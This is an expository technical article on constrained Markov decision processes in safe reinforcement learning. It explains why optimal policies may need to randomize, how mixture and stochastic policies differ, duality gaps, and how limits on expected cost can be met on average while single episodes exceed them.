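# Randomized policies in constrained Markov decision processes and safety limits met only on average

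## Constrained decision problems and three sources of chance

A Markov decision process models a decision problem that unfolds in steps. At each step, a decision maker observes the current state and takes an action, and the state and action together determine a reward and the probability of each possible next state. In a constrained Markov decision process, or constrained MDP, the decision maker tries to collect as much reward as possible while keeping one or more costs under stated limits. Engineers have used constrained MDPs for communication networks, queues and inventories. Researchers in reinforcement learning, the training of decision rules by trial and error, now use them to state safety requirements. The limits apply to expected costs, which are averages over all random outcomes.

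A warehouse robot makes two trips per shift from a loading dock to a shelf. The short aisle earns a reward of 10 per trip, but people work there, and one short trip in five ends in a hard stop in front of a worker. The long aisle is empty but slower, and earns 6 per trip. Each hard stop has a cost of 1, and the warehouse allows an average of 0.1 hard stops per shift. One shift is an episode, a run of the process from start to end. "At the dock" is the state in which the robot must act, "short" and "long" are the actions, and a policy is a rule for choosing between them. Always taking the short aisle earns 20 per episode at an expected cost of 0.4, four times the limit, while always taking the long aisle earns 12 at no cost.

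In general, a constrained MDP consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a distribution $\rho$ of the starting state, transition probabilities $P(s'\mid s,a)$, a reward $r(s,a)$, costs $c_1(s,a),\dots,c_m(s,a)$ and cost limits $d_1,\dots,d_m$. For an episode of $H$ steps, write

$$J_r(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t)\Big],\qquad J_{c_i}(\pi)=\mathbb{E}_\pi\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H} c_i(s_t,a_t)\Big]$$

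for the expected total reward and the expected total cost of a policy $\pi$. The problem is then

$$\max_\pi\; J_r(\pi)\quad\text{subject to}\quad J_{c_i}(\pi)\le d_i \;\text{ for } i=1,\dots,m.$$

Wachi, Shen and Sui (2024), in *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning*, list seven common ways to write a safety constraint and count this one among the most popular. Their version also discounts, giving later steps less weight. Others, including Feinberg, Jaśkiewicz and Nowak (2019) in *Constrained discounted Markov decision processes with Borel state spaces*, require the expected reward to be at least some threshold. Negating both the reward and the threshold gives the "at most" form.

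### Deterministic, stochastic and mixture policies

A deterministic policy always takes the same action in the same state. The warehouse has only two deterministic policies, always short and always long. A stochastic policy draws the action at random each time the process visits a state, for instance "short with probability 1/4" before every trip. A mixture policy picks one policy at random from a set before the run and follows that policy throughout. The policies in the set are the mixture's components. One mixture for the warehouse picks "always short" with probability 1/4 and "always long" with probability 3/4.

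Terminology varies across the literature, so readers have to check when a policy randomizes. *Optimal Policies for Controlled Markov Chains with a Constraint* (Beutler and Ross, 1985) uses "mixed policy" for a rule that tosses a biased coin at every step, which is a stochastic policy in the terms above. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) uses "mixture policy" for a single random draw from all the policies that a training run has produced.

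Both warehouse policies with the 1/4 in them earn the same and cost the same on average. They do not produce the same episodes.

| Policy | Expected reward | Expected hard stops | Episodes with exactly one | Episodes with two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stochastic: short with probability 1/4 on each trip | 14 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 0.25% |
| Mixture: always short with probability 1/4, otherwise always long | 14 | 0.1 | 8% | 1% |

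The mixture has fewer episodes with a hard stop but four times as many with two hard stops. A constraint on the expected number of stops does not distinguish between the two policies.

A mixture can also match the stochastic policy exactly, episode by episode. Suppose the operator tosses both coins before the shift and writes down the results. The outcome is one of four plans: short–short (probability 1/16), short–long (3/16), long–short (3/16) or long–long (9/16). Each plan is deterministic if the rule may depend on the history, which shows which trip comes next. Randomizing along the way therefore amounts to drawing a history-dependent deterministic policy at the start. Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau (2025), in *Absorbing Markov Decision Processes*, credit earlier work with the general result that every policy is a mixture of deterministic ones. They also prove that if the problem has $d$ reward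 and cost functions in all, a mixture of at most $d+1$ deterministic policies, none of which needs the history, can match the expected totals of any policy. Their theorem assumes that the process ends in finite expected time under every policy, with a tail that vanishes uniformly. Discounted problems satisfy this assumption.

A mixture can also be converted into a single stochastic policy by weighting each component's action probabilities by how often it visits the state, as well as by its weight in the mixture. Suppose a component with weight 1/4 passes a certain junction in every episode and turns left there, while a component with weight 3/4 passes it in one episode out of three and turns right. Each component then accounts for half the visits, so the matching stochastic policy turns left with probability 1/2, whereas simply averaging the action probabilities would give 1/4. The blog post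 *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* proves that, in discounted problems, the matching policy takes each action in a state with probability equal to that action's share of the expected discounted visits to the state. This result can fail for long-run averages. Kallenberg (2012), in *Derman's book as inspiration*, describes problems in which the process can settle into separate groups of states, and there the best policy may need action probabilities that change with time.

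### Where chance enters the expected cost

Three kinds of chance sit inside $J_c$. For a mixture with components $\pi_1,\dots,\pi_n$ and weights $w_1,\dots,w_n$, the expected cost written out in full is

$$J_c=\sum_{i}\underbrace{w_i}_{\text{policy draw}}\;\sum_{s_1,a_1,\dots,s_{H},a_H,s_{H+1}}\underbrace{\rho(s_1)}_{\text{environment}}\prod_{t=1}^{H}\underbrace{\pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)}_{\text{action draw}}\;\underbrace{P(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)}_{\text{environment}}\;\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{H}c(s_t,a_t)\Big].$$

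When the cost of a step is random, as with a hard stop, $c(s,a)$ denotes the mean cost, and that randomness is also part of the environment.

Chance in the environment includes the starting state, the transitions and random costs. No policy can remove this chance, but it can still loosen the constraint. Suppose the dock is closed on half the shifts and the robot makes no trips. Those shifts have no hard stops, so on the open shifts the robot may take the short aisle with probability 1/2 instead of 1/4 and still average 0.1 hard stops. The starting state has a similar effect in the two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*. The best policy must always refrain from the tempting action if every episode starts in the state where it is available, but refraining one time in three is enough if only 60% of episodes start there.

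The policy makes a new action draw at every visit to a state, so the effects of these draws tend to even out within a long episode and across many episodes. A deterministic policy makes no such draw, so the factor $\pi_i(a_t\mid s_t)$ is 0 or 1.

The spread of outcomes depends on how often the warehouse draws a policy. If it redraws from its mixture before every shift, a thousand shifts produce about 100 hard stops. If it draws once and keeps the result, a thousand shifts produce about 400 hard stops with probability 1/4 and none with probability 3/4. The expected number is 100 in both cases, but with a single draw no robot runs at that average rate.

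Published constraints differ in how many of the three sources of chance they average over. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) takes its expectation over only environment chance, meaning the initial state and the noise in the dynamics. The survey by Wachi and colleagues takes the expectation over random sequences of states and actions, which includes the action draw. The training guarantees that Müller and colleagues criticize hold for a policy drawn at random from all those produced in training, so they average over all three sources. In the widest sense, an average guarantee means that the limit holds in expectation over every source of chance, including the policy's own randomization.

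### Occupancy measure, Lagrangian, multiplier and Slater condition

The occupancy measure of a policy, $\mu_\pi(s,a)$, is the expected number of times, discounted or not, that the policy takes action $a$ in state $s$. The warehouse's stochastic policy has $\mu(\text{dock},\text{short})=0.5$ and $\mu(\text{dock},\text{long})=1.5$. Multiplying these counts by the reward and cost of each action gives an expected reward of $0.5\times10+1.5\times6=14$ and an expected cost of $0.5\times0.2=0.1$. Both totals are linear in $\mu$, and mixing policies mixes their occupancy measures in the same proportions. For finitely many states and actions, the constrained problem is therefore a linear program over occupancy measures, which standard software can solve when the model is known and not too large.

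The Lagrangian moves the limits into the objective by putting a price on each cost:

$$L(\pi,\lambda)=J_r(\pi)-\sum_{i=1}^{m}\lambda_i\,\big(J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i\big),\qquad \lambda_i\ge0.$$

The penalty $\lambda_i$ is the multiplier. In the warehouse its critical value is 20 per hard stop, because a short trip is then worth $10-20\times0.2=6$, the same as a long one. At 19 the short aisle is better on every trip, and at 21 the long aisle is. At 20 every policy scores $L=14$, even "always short", which exceeds the limit fourfold. So at the right multiplier the best constrained policy maximizes $L$, but other policies can too, including ones that break the limit. For this reason, *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* calls the hope of solving the problem by finding the right multiplier and then maximizing "seriously flawed". Primal-dual training, which alternates between adjusting the policy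 and the multiplier, must also handle this tie.

The Slater condition requires that some policy stay strictly below every limit. In the warehouse, "Always long" does so, with a cost of 0 against a limit of 0.1. The gap between such a policy's cost and the limit, called its slack, bounds the multiplier. When each step's reward lies between 0 and 1, Müller and colleagues bound the optimal multipliers by the number of steps divided by the policy's smallest slack under any limit. A sharper bound replaces the number of steps with the reward the policy gives up relative to the best policy within the limits. "Always long" gives up 2 and has a slack of 0.1, so the multiplier is at most $2/0.1=20$, which is its exact value here. If the limit were zero hard stops, no policy would have any slack, so the condition would fail and the bound would not apply.

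### From queueing networks to safe reinforcement learning

Linear programs for Markov decision processes date from 1960. Kallenberg traces work on added constraints to a chapter of Cyrus Derman's 1970 book *Finite State Markovian Decision Processes*. Derman and Veinott followed in 1972 with a two-page note, *Constrained Markov decision chains*. By the 1980s computer networks had become a leading application. Beutler and Ross chose a long-run average as their criterion because such systems handle a great many messages in a very short time. Eitan Altman's 1999 book *Constrained Markov Decision Processes* collected the theory for a controller with several objectives, such as delay, loss and throughput. Papers on safe reinforcement learning still cite it for the definition of a constrained Markov decision process.

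Ray, Achiam and Amodei of OpenAI made the fullest case for bringing the framework into safety work in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019). They argued that a designer should specify safety separately from task performance, instead of following the usual practice of subtracting a penalty for dangerous behavior from the reward. Nobody can check before training which penalty corresponds to a desired level of safety. Too small a penalty yields unsafe behavior, and too large a one may leave the system unable to learn anything. In the warehouse example, raising the penalty from 19 to 21 switches the robot from using the short aisle on every trip to never using it. A cost limit, by contrast, is a number that a safety engineer can state and defend. To the objection that someone still has to write the cost function correctly, Ray and colleagues replied that methods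 for learning rewards from human data can also learn costs. That is fair, but getting the cost right remains as difficult as before.

Existing algorithms also carry over to constrained MDPs with little change, because an expected total cost has the same mathematical form as an expected total reward. Wachi and colleagues give this as a reason for the formulation's popularity. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still calls the constrained MDP the most common mathematical framework for safe reinforcement learning.

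A limit on an average became less informative when its use moved from networks to safety. An operator who sends millions of messages experiences something close to the average delay, and one late message does little harm. A hard stop in front of a worker is a single event, so any shift that has one reaches at least ten times the warehouse's limit of 0.1. *A Review On Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2025) notes that a constraint on expected cumulative cost is weaker than a requirement of safety at every time step, and that many algorithms built on it do not by themselves keep each run safe. Anyone who must approve such a system will see particular episodes, and usually one installed policy, so they need to know what a limit on an expectation implies for each.

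## Why the best policy may have to randomize, and by how much

Without a cost limit, a decision maker never needs to randomize. The expected value of a randomly chosen action is an average over the possible actions, and an average cannot exceed its largest term, so always taking the best action is at least as good. With a cost limit, the best action may cost too much to take every time, while never taking it leaves part of the allowance unused. Taking it with the right probability makes the expected cost equal the limit.

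### A coin flip between two paths

*Mixed Strategy for Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (Ono, El Chamie and colleagues, 2016) introduces the effect with a driver who must reach a goal with at most a 1% chance of failure. Path A has an expected travel cost of 20 and fails 0.5% of the time, while path B has an expected travel cost of 10 and fails 1.5% of the time. In constrained MDP terms, the reward is minus the travel cost, and the constrained cost is the failure probability. If the driver must settle on one path, only A meets the limit, so the expected travel cost is 20. Choosing between the paths by tossing a fair coin before setting out lowers the expected travel cost to 15, with a failure probability of exactly 1%.

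On a graph with failure probability on the horizontal axis and travel cost on the vertical axis, A is at the upper left and B is at the lower right. Taking B with probability $q$ gives a failure probability of $0.5\%+q\times1\%$ and a travel cost of $20-10q$, which trace a straight segment from A to B as $q$ runs from 0 to 1. The limit is a vertical line at 1%, which crosses the segment at its midpoint, where the travel cost is 15. The only deterministic choice that meets the limit is A, with a travel cost of 20.

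How much randomizing saves depends on the limit. With a limit of 0.7%, the driver can take B one time in five and pay 18 on average, a saving of 2. With a limit of 1.4%, the driver can take B nine times in ten and pay 11 on average, a saving of 9. With a limit of 1.5%, the driver can always take B, so randomizing saves nothing.

Now suppose that the driver faces no limit but incurs a penalty of $\lambda$ per unit of failure probability. The total is then $20+0.005\lambda$ for path A and $10+0.015\lambda$ for path B. The totals are equal at $\lambda=1{,}000$, or 10 per percentage point, which is the rate at which the segment falls. At any other $\lambda$, the driver prefers one of the paths. At 1,000, as at the warehouse's critical multiplier, every choice ties. If the driver takes B with probability $q$, the expected travel cost is $20-10q$ and the expected penalty is $5+10q$, which add up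 to 25 for every $q$. No fixed $\lambda$ therefore makes the fair coin the only best choice.

Comparing all prices at once does single it out. After subtracting the price of the permitted 1%, the driver's total is

$$L(q,\lambda)=20-10q+\lambda\,(0.01q-0.005).$$

With the fair coin, the bracket is zero, so the total is 15 at any price. With a larger $q$, a high enough price makes the total arbitrarily large. With a smaller $q$, the total at a price of zero is $20-10q$, which is more than 15. The fair coin therefore has the lowest worst-case total over all prices. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Every strategy breaks even against an opponent who plays the three moves equally often, but only an equal mix remains safe if the opponent adjusts.

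The comparison also explains why randomizing can help the driver even though nature does not react to the driver's choices. Ono and colleagues raise this as a puzzle because, in game theory, a player gains nothing by randomizing against an opponent who does not react. Their answer is that the objective and the constraint conflict like two players inside one controller.

### The linear program and its vertices

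The same picture holds for problems with many states, with occupancy measures in place of points on a graph. In a discounted problem, each step counts $\gamma$ times as much as the step before it, for some $\gamma$ between 0 and 1. The best occupancy measure solves the linear program

$$\max_{\mu\ge0}\;\sum_{s,a}r(s,a)\,\mu(s,a)$$

$$\text{subject to}\quad\sum_a\mu(s,a)=\rho(s)+\gamma\sum_{s',a'}P(s\mid s',a')\,\mu(s',a')\;\text{ for every state } s,$$

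$$\sum_{s,a}c_i(s,a)\,\mu(s,a)\le d_i\;\text{ for } i=1,\dots,m.$$

The equation for each state $s$ requires the discounted visits to $s$ to equal the share of episodes that start there plus the discounted arrivals from all states. Dividing the solution's $\mu(s,a)$ by its total for state $s$ gives the probability that the policy takes action $a$ in $s$.

The occupancy measures that satisfy the balance equations form a polytope, a solid with flat faces. Denardo, Feinberg and Rothblum recall in *On Occupation Measures for Total-Reward MDPs* that its corners, or vertices, are exactly the occupancy measures of the deterministic policies. A linear objective always reaches its maximum at some vertex, which also shows that a problem without limits has a deterministic solution. Each cost limit cuts off part of the polytope and can create new vertices along the cut. In the two-path example, the polytope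 is the segment from A to B. The limit cuts it at the midpoint, and the new vertex there is the occupancy measure of the policy that flips a fair coin.

Counting variables shows how much a policy has to randomize. Add to each limit a slack variable $z_i\ge0$ for the unused part of the allowance, so that the limit becomes an equation:

$$\sum_{s,a}c_i(s,a)\,\mu(s,a)+z_i=d_i.$$

With $|S|$ states and $m$ limits, the program now has $|S|+m$ equations. By a standard result of linear programming, a vertex has at most as many positive variables as equations. Every state that the policy visits needs at least one positive $\mu(s,a)$, because the policy must take some action there. A state that the policy never visits has no positive variables, and we can leave its equation out of the count. So after we count one positive variable for each visited state, at most $m$ remain.

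So if some policy meets all $m$ limits, there is an optimal policy that uses at most $m$ more actions than a deterministic policy would. In a problem with 1,000 states and two limits, such a policy may randomize between two actions in each of two states, or among three actions in one state, and it acts deterministically everywhere else. A limit with room to spare has a positive slack variable, which takes the place of one of the $m$ extra actions, so only binding limits can require randomizing.

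*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* credits this bound to Altman's book. The 1989 paper *Randomized and Past-Dependent Policies for Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* proves a version for long-run averages, assuming the process settles into a single group of states under every deterministic policy. The same counting argument applies to some problems without a cost limit. *On the Maximization of Long-Run Reward CVaR for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) maximizes conditional value at risk, the average over one tail of the reward distribution. Its linear program has at most $|S|+2$ independent constraints, and one auxiliary variable is always positive at the optimum. That leaves at most $|S|+1$ positive variables for actions, so some optimal policy randomizes in at most one state.

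### From one stochastic policy to a few deterministic ones

An optimal policy can also be a mixture of at most $m+1$ deterministic policies. Each policy corresponds to a point whose $m+1$ coordinates are its expected reward and its $m$ expected costs. The points for mixtures of deterministic policies fill the convex hull of the deterministic policies' points, which is the set of all their weighted averages. By Carathéodory's theorem, any point of a convex hull in $n$ dimensions is a weighted average of at most $n+1$ of the original points.

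Applying Carathéodory's theorem directly gives $m+2$ policies, the same number as Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau's bound and one more than an optimal policy needs. But the optimum lies on the boundary of the hull, because no mixture has the same costs and a higher reward. It is therefore on a flat face of at most $m$ dimensions, where $m+1$ policies are enough. With a single limit, two deterministic policies are enough. Ono and colleagues derive the same bound for problems with continuous states and actions. Their proof applies the theorem to the whole hull and skips the boundary step, but the bound is still correct.

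Piunovskiy and Zhang (2024), in *Extreme occupation measures in Markov decision processes with an absorbing state*, extend the bound to problems in which some policies may never finish. They assume that costs are nonnegative and that any policy with an infinite expected duration also has an infinite total cost in the objective or in one of the constraints. Their theorem guarantees that at least one optimal policy is a mixture of this kind, though others may not be.

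Their example has two costly states, and the process is equally likely to enter either one first. Each step in either state costs 1, the limit on expected cost is 3, and the objective is zero everywhere, so every policy within the limit is optimal. In state 1 the policy can wait or move on to state 2, and from state 2 it can end the process with probability 1/2 per step. Deterministic policies that finish have an expected cost of 2.5. A policy that tosses a fair coin at each step in state 1 to decide whether to move on spends an average of two steps there instead of one, which raises the expected cost to 3. No weighted average of deterministic policies has this cost, because those that finish all cost 2.5 and the rest wait forever at infinite cost.

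Under Dufour and Prieto-Rumeau's assumptions, by contrast, every stochastic policy does split into deterministic ones. For a policy that randomizes in only one state, Denardo and colleagues give a simple formula for the weights. The weight of the component that always takes action $a$ in that state is

$$\frac{\text{expected number of times the stochastic policy takes } a \text{ there}}{\text{expected number of visits to the state if the policy always took } a}.$$

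Suppose a robot at a jammed door tosses a fair coin to decide between trying the door and leaving for good. Half of all tries fail and bring the robot back to the same decision, where it tosses the coin again. On average, it faces the decision 4/3 times and tries the door 2/3 times. A robot that always tries would face the decision, and try the door, twice on average. The coin-tossing robot therefore has the same averages as one that chooses a fixed policy at the start, picking "always try" with probability $(2/3)/2=1/3$ and "always leave" with probability 2/3.

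Feinberg and Rothblum, in *Splitting randomized stationary policies in total-reward Markov decision processes* (2012), provide an efficient algorithm for policies that randomize in several states. It lists the deterministic policies so that each differs from the one before in exactly one state. The version that Denardo and colleagues describe works as follows:

1. Start with any deterministic policy that uses only actions the stochastic policy uses.
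2. Give it the largest weight that does not exceed the stochastic policy's count for any action in any state. At that weight, at least one action in one state is used up.
3. Switch to another action in that state, keep the rest of the policy, and repeat with the counts that remain.

Each round uses up at least one action, so a policy with $m$ extra actions needs at most $m+1$ components. Some policies on the list may receive zero weight. In one of Denardo and colleagues' examples, a policy tosses a fair coin in each of two unconnected states. Two equally weighted policies that differ in both states reproduce it, and the policy between them on the list has zero weight.

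With one limit, the two components of such a split differ in exactly one state, but their behavior can still differ greatly. The warehouse robot's two deterministic policies differ only at the dock, yet the constrained quantity is four times its limit under one and zero under the other.

Counting limits can overstate how many components a mixture needs when some of the limited quantities determine others. Sun and Pappas (2026), in *Resource-Constrained Semantic-Aware Remote Estimation with Overlapping Sensor Coverage*, study a scheduler that decides which of several sensors may transmit. Each sensor's long-run transmission frequency is limited, and so is the total. At most one sensor transmits at a time, so the total frequency is the sum of the individual ones. With $k$ sensors there are $k+1$ limits but only $k$ independent quantities, which reduces the number of components from $k+2$ to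 $k+1$.

More generally, if the limits that bind at the optimum have $r$ independent cost functions, at most $r+1$ deterministic components are enough. Sun and Pappas prove this by taking an optimum at a vertex of the permitted region and considering the smallest face of the occupancy polytope that contains it. If that face had more than $r$ dimensions, it would contain a direction along which none of the binding costs changes. The optimum could then move slightly either way along that direction and stay within the limits, which is impossible at a vertex. The face therefore has at most $r$ dimensions, and Carathéodory's theorem gives $r+1$ components. Each component is a deterministic policy together with a group of states in which it settles, because a deterministic policy may settle into different groups from different starting states.

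### The gain from randomizing equals the duality gap

Let $V_D$ be the highest expected reward of any deterministic policy within the limits, and $V_M$ the highest expected reward of any mixture of deterministic policies within them. The gain from randomizing is $V_M-V_D$. It has an exact counterpart in terms of multipliers. With the same Lagrangian $L(\pi,\lambda)$ as before, define

$$g(\lambda)=\max_{\pi\ \text{deterministic}}L(\pi,\lambda),\qquad g^*=\min_{\lambda\ge0}g(\lambda).$$

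A policy within the limits has $L(\pi,\lambda)\ge J_r(\pi)$, because each penalty term adds zero or a positive amount. So $g(\lambda)$ is at least $V_D$ for every $\lambda$, and the difference $g^*-V_D$ is the duality gap. Ono and colleagues prove that the gain equals this gap, or equivalently that $V_M=g^*$.

Half of the proof uses the averaging argument from the case without limits. The Lagrangian of a mixture is the weighted average of its components' Lagrangians, so it cannot exceed the largest of them. Allowing mixtures therefore leaves $g$ unchanged, and $V_M\le g^*$.

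For the other half, let $v(d)$ be the best expected reward of a mixture under limits $d=(d_1,\dots,d_m)$. Take a best mixture for limits $d'$ and another for limits $d''$, and draw between them with probabilities $\kappa$ and $1-\kappa$. The combined policy stays within the limits $\kappa d'+(1-\kappa)d''$ and earns $\kappa v(d')+(1-\kappa)v(d'')$. So $v$ is concave, meaning that its graph never dips below a straight line between two of its points. Under the Slater condition, there is then a line, or a plane if there are several limits, that touches the graph at $d$ and lies on or above it everywhere else. Call its slopes $\lambda_i$. They are not negative, because loosening a limit cannot lower the best reward. For every policy $\pi$,

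$$J_r(\pi)\;\le\;v\big(J_c(\pi)\big)\;\le\;v(d)+\sum_i\lambda_i\big(J_{c_i}(\pi)-d_i\big).$$

Moving the sum to the left side gives $L(\pi,\lambda)\le v(d)=V_M$ for every $\pi$. Hence $g^*\le g(\lambda)\le V_M$, and the two halves together give $V_M=g^*$.

The two-path example minimizes cost, so we take the lower of the two totals, $20-0.005\lambda$ and $10+0.005\lambda$, which peaks at 15 when $\lambda=1{,}000$. The best deterministic choice costs 20, so the gap is 5, which is also the amount saved by flipping a coin. *Learning-Based Stochastic Optimal Control with Infinite-Horizon Probabilistic Constraints* (2026) uses the same random draw between two policies to prove that there is no gap under a limit on risk, without assuming that a best policy exists.

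An engineer can use this result to bound the gain from randomizing without building a mixture. Any multiplier gives a valid bound, even a poorly chosen one. With a multiplier of 800, the totals for the two paths are 16 and 14, so no policy within the limit can have a travel cost below 14. Always taking A has a travel cost of 20, so randomizing can lower that by at most 6.

Randomizing helps only if at least one component of the mixture exceeds a limit. If every component stayed within the limits, the one with the highest reward would do at least as well as the mixture.

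For a single limit, Ono and colleagues find the best mixture by searching for the critical multiplier. They start with one value that is too low and one that is too high, and solve the unconstrained problem at a value in between. If the resulting deterministic policy exceeds the limit, the new value replaces the low one, and otherwise it replaces the high one. As the interval shrinks, the search ends with a policy of cost $c_{\text{high}}$ above the limit $d$ and a policy of cost $c_{\text{low}}$ at or below it. The mixture draws the costlier policy with probability

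$$\frac{d-c_{\text{low}}}{c_{\text{high}}-c_{\text{low}}}.$$

In *Computing Optimal Joint Chance Constrained Control Policies*, Schmid, Fochesato and colleagues (2023) use a similar search for a limit on the probability of ever leaving a safe region. Whether an episode counts as safe depends on its whole history, so they add a state variable that drops from 1 to 0 when the process first leaves the region, then stays at 0. The failure probability is then the expected value of a cost at the end of the episode. The best policy is again a mixture of two deterministic policies, whose actions may depend on the added variable.

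### When randomizing gains nothing

If an optimal multiplier exists, the gain from randomizing is zero exactly when a single deterministic policy maximizes the Lagrangian at that multiplier, stays within every limit, and uses up every limit whose multiplier is positive. These are the optimality conditions of Ono and colleagues for a mixture that puts all its weight on one component.

A policy passes these tests most easily when the limits do not bind, because all multipliers can then be zero and the best unconstrained policy is already acceptable. A deterministic policy may also meet the limit exactly, as path B does at 1.5%. *Strong Duality and Dual Ascent Approach to Continuous-Time Chance-Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control* (2025) gives conditions under which only one policy is optimal at the best multiplier and that policy also solves the constrained problem, so there is no need to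 randomize between tied policies. Feinberg and Piunovskiy (2018) prove in *Sufficiency of Deterministic Policies for Atomless Discounted and Uniformly Absorbing MDPs* that continuous randomness in the environment can also make randomizing the policy unnecessary.

More generally, mixing can help only if the points for the deterministic policies on the graph of rewards and costs form a nonconvex set. If the set is convex, mixing adds no new points. Even a nonconvex set doesn't guarantee a gain, because the optimum may lie on a part of the boundary that has no dent.

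A finite problem has finitely many deterministic policies, so their expected costs take only finitely many values. If a limit has a positive multiplier, any optimal policy must use up that limit exactly. With one binding limit, every optimal policy therefore randomizes, except at finitely many values of the limit. Sun and Pappas show this in a numerical case with three signal sources and two sensors, where the scheduler may transmit in at most half of all time slots. The deterministic policies that are optimal for some value of the multiplier transmit either less or more often than that, so the best schedule has to randomize.

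Randomizing may gain little even when the exact optimum requires it. If many deterministic policies have closely spaced costs, the best one within the limit may come very near the optimum. Ono and colleagues compared the best mixture of plans with the best single plan on 200 problems in which a vehicle had to cross a plane past four square obstacles of random size and position. The planner minimized total control effort under a limit on the probability of hitting an obstacle. The two required the same effort in 163 problems. The mixture required less in the other 37 (18.5%), but the improvement was often marginal.

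Randomizing probably had little to offer in these problems because the planner could adjust its controls continuously, so a single plan could usually move closer to an obstacle until it had used up the permitted risk. Randomizing helps only when there is an either-or choice, such as which side of an obstacle to pass, and the gains can be larger when such choices dominate. It saves 25% in the two-path example, which Ono and colleagues constructed to make the point, and about a fifth of the expected path length in one of their grid path-planning problems. An engineer who rules out randomization will thus often lose little, but the loss in another problem can't be inferred from the test on random obstacles. Computing $g(\lambda)$ for that problem does give a bound on the loss.

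### Dependence on the starting state

In the worst case, allowing only deterministic policies can reduce performance by as much as the whole difference between the best and the worst policy. This happens in the two-state example in *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis*, where the best policy changes with the starting distribution.

In the left state, the policy can stay, with no reward and no cost, or move right, with a reward of 1 and a cost of 1. In the right state it can only stay, with a reward of 1 and a cost of −1, which acts as a credit. The cost limit is 0, and the discount is so heavy that only the first step counts. Let $\beta$ be the probability of starting on the left and $p$ the probability of staying there. Then

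$$J_r=\beta(1-p)+(1-\beta),\qquad J_c=\beta(1-p)-(1-\beta).$$

The reward falls as $p$ rises, so the best policy stays as rarely as the limit allows. If $\beta$ is at least 1/2, this means

$$p^*=\frac{2\beta-1}{\beta}.$$

| Episodes that start on the left | Best probability of staying | Reward of the best policy | Reward of the best deterministic policy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 0 | 1 | 1 |
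| 51% | 0.04 | 0.98 | 0.49 |
| 60% | 0.33 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 75% | 0.67 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 100% | 1 | 0 | 0 |

At 50%, always moving right just meets the limit. At 51%, it slightly exceeds the limit, and the only deterministic policy left is to always stay, which earns about half as much. Always staying also earns the least of any available policy, so using only deterministic policies loses almost the whole range of possible reward.

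The best $p$ varies because episodes that start on the right earn credits, which the policy uses on the left. The more episodes start on the right, the more often the policy can move and still meet the constraint. An unconstrained MDP has no such link between starting states, and one deterministic policy is best from all of them. The multiplier does not show how the best $p$ depends on $\beta$, because it equals 1 for every $\beta$ strictly between 1/2 and 1. At that value, moving and staying are equally good on the left.

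A policy that meets its limit under one mix of starting states can therefore break it under another. When 60% of episodes start on the left, the best policy stays one time in three. If that share rises to 75%, the same policy has an expected cost of $0.75\times\tfrac{2}{3}-0.25=0.25$, which is above the limit of 0. Anyone who approves a policy based on its expected cost has to know which starting distribution the calculation assumed and repeat the calculation if that distribution changes.

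Solving the problem separately for each starting state does not always avoid the difficulty. Feinstein, Kováčová and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-objective Markov Decision Process*, give an example with two states, A and B, and two actions. Each action always incurs a different kind of cost, and neither affects where the process goes next. A policy can take only the first action from start A, or only the second from start B. A single policy can do both if it remembers the starting state, but not if it depends only on the current state and the time, because episodes from the two starts can later reach the same state and need different actions there.

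Long-run averages behave differently if the process can get from any state to any other. The best value that Sun and Pappas find for their scheduler is the same from every starting state, because the scheduler can first steer the system wherever it needs to go, and the finite time this takes does not affect a long-run average.

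## Reading an average guarantee for a single episode

A policy can meet all its limits on average and still break one of them in every episode. In *Finding Optimal Deterministic Policies for Constrained Stochastic Shortest Path Problems*, Schmalz and Trevizan (2024) give the example of a trip from A to B at one of three speeds. The traveler wants to spend as little money as possible while keeping expected fuel and expected time to at most 5 each.

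| Policy | Money | Fuel | Time |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Slow | 1 | 1 | 7 |
| Medium | 7 | 5 | 4 |
| Fast | 5 | 9 | 2 |
| Slow with probability 0.6, otherwise fast | 2.6 | 4.2 | 5 |

The random choice in the last row is the best policy under these limits. But every slow trip takes 7 units of time and every fast trip uses 9 units of fuel, so no trip meets both limits. The environment is deterministic here, so trips differ from the average only because the policy chooses at random. Six trips in ten take 2 units too long and four in ten finish 3 units early, so the deviations cancel in the average. This is error cancellation, in which overly safe episodes compensate for unsafe ones.

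When there is only one limit, at least some episodes stay within it, because the episodes' costs cannot all exceed their average. There may be no episode that stays within every limit when there are two or more, as on this trip.

Traveling at medium speed meets both limits every time, but costs 7 instead of 2.6. Schmalz and Trevizan note that when the environment is random, a single run of a deterministic policy can still break a limit, because the policy's guarantee also covers only the expectation.

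Guarantees in safe reinforcement learning often include a probability, which is easy to mistake for the probability that an episode is safe. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* proves that, with probability at least $1-2\delta$, every policy selected for execution keeps its expected cost within the limit. This probability is over the randomness of learning and of sampling models, and the cost of a single run can still exceed the limit. *Near-optimal Conservative Exploration in Reinforcement Learning under Episode-wise Constraints* (2023) gives an algorithm that can use a mixture of two policies in an episode. Its constraint applies to each episode, but the guarantee is that the expected total meets the constraint with high probability. This expectation averages over the random choice between the two policies.

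### One draw per episode or one per step

A single warehouse trip has only one decision. With two trips per shift, a mixture policy and a stochastic policy with the same expected cost already produced different episodes, and over many steps they differ far more. Suppose an episode has 100 steps, the costly action costs 1 each time, the alternative costs nothing, and the limit on the expected total cost is 20. A mixture policy could randomize once before the episode, taking the costly action at every step with probability 0.2 and never taking it otherwise. A stochastic policy could take the costly action with probability 0.2 at each step, independently of the other steps. Both have an expected total cost of 20.

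| | One draw per episode | A new draw at every step |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Standard deviation of the cost | 40 | 4 |
| Episodes that cost more than 20 | 20% | 44% |
| Episodes that cost more than 35 | 20% | 0.015% |
| Average excess in episodes above 20 | 80 | 3.6 |
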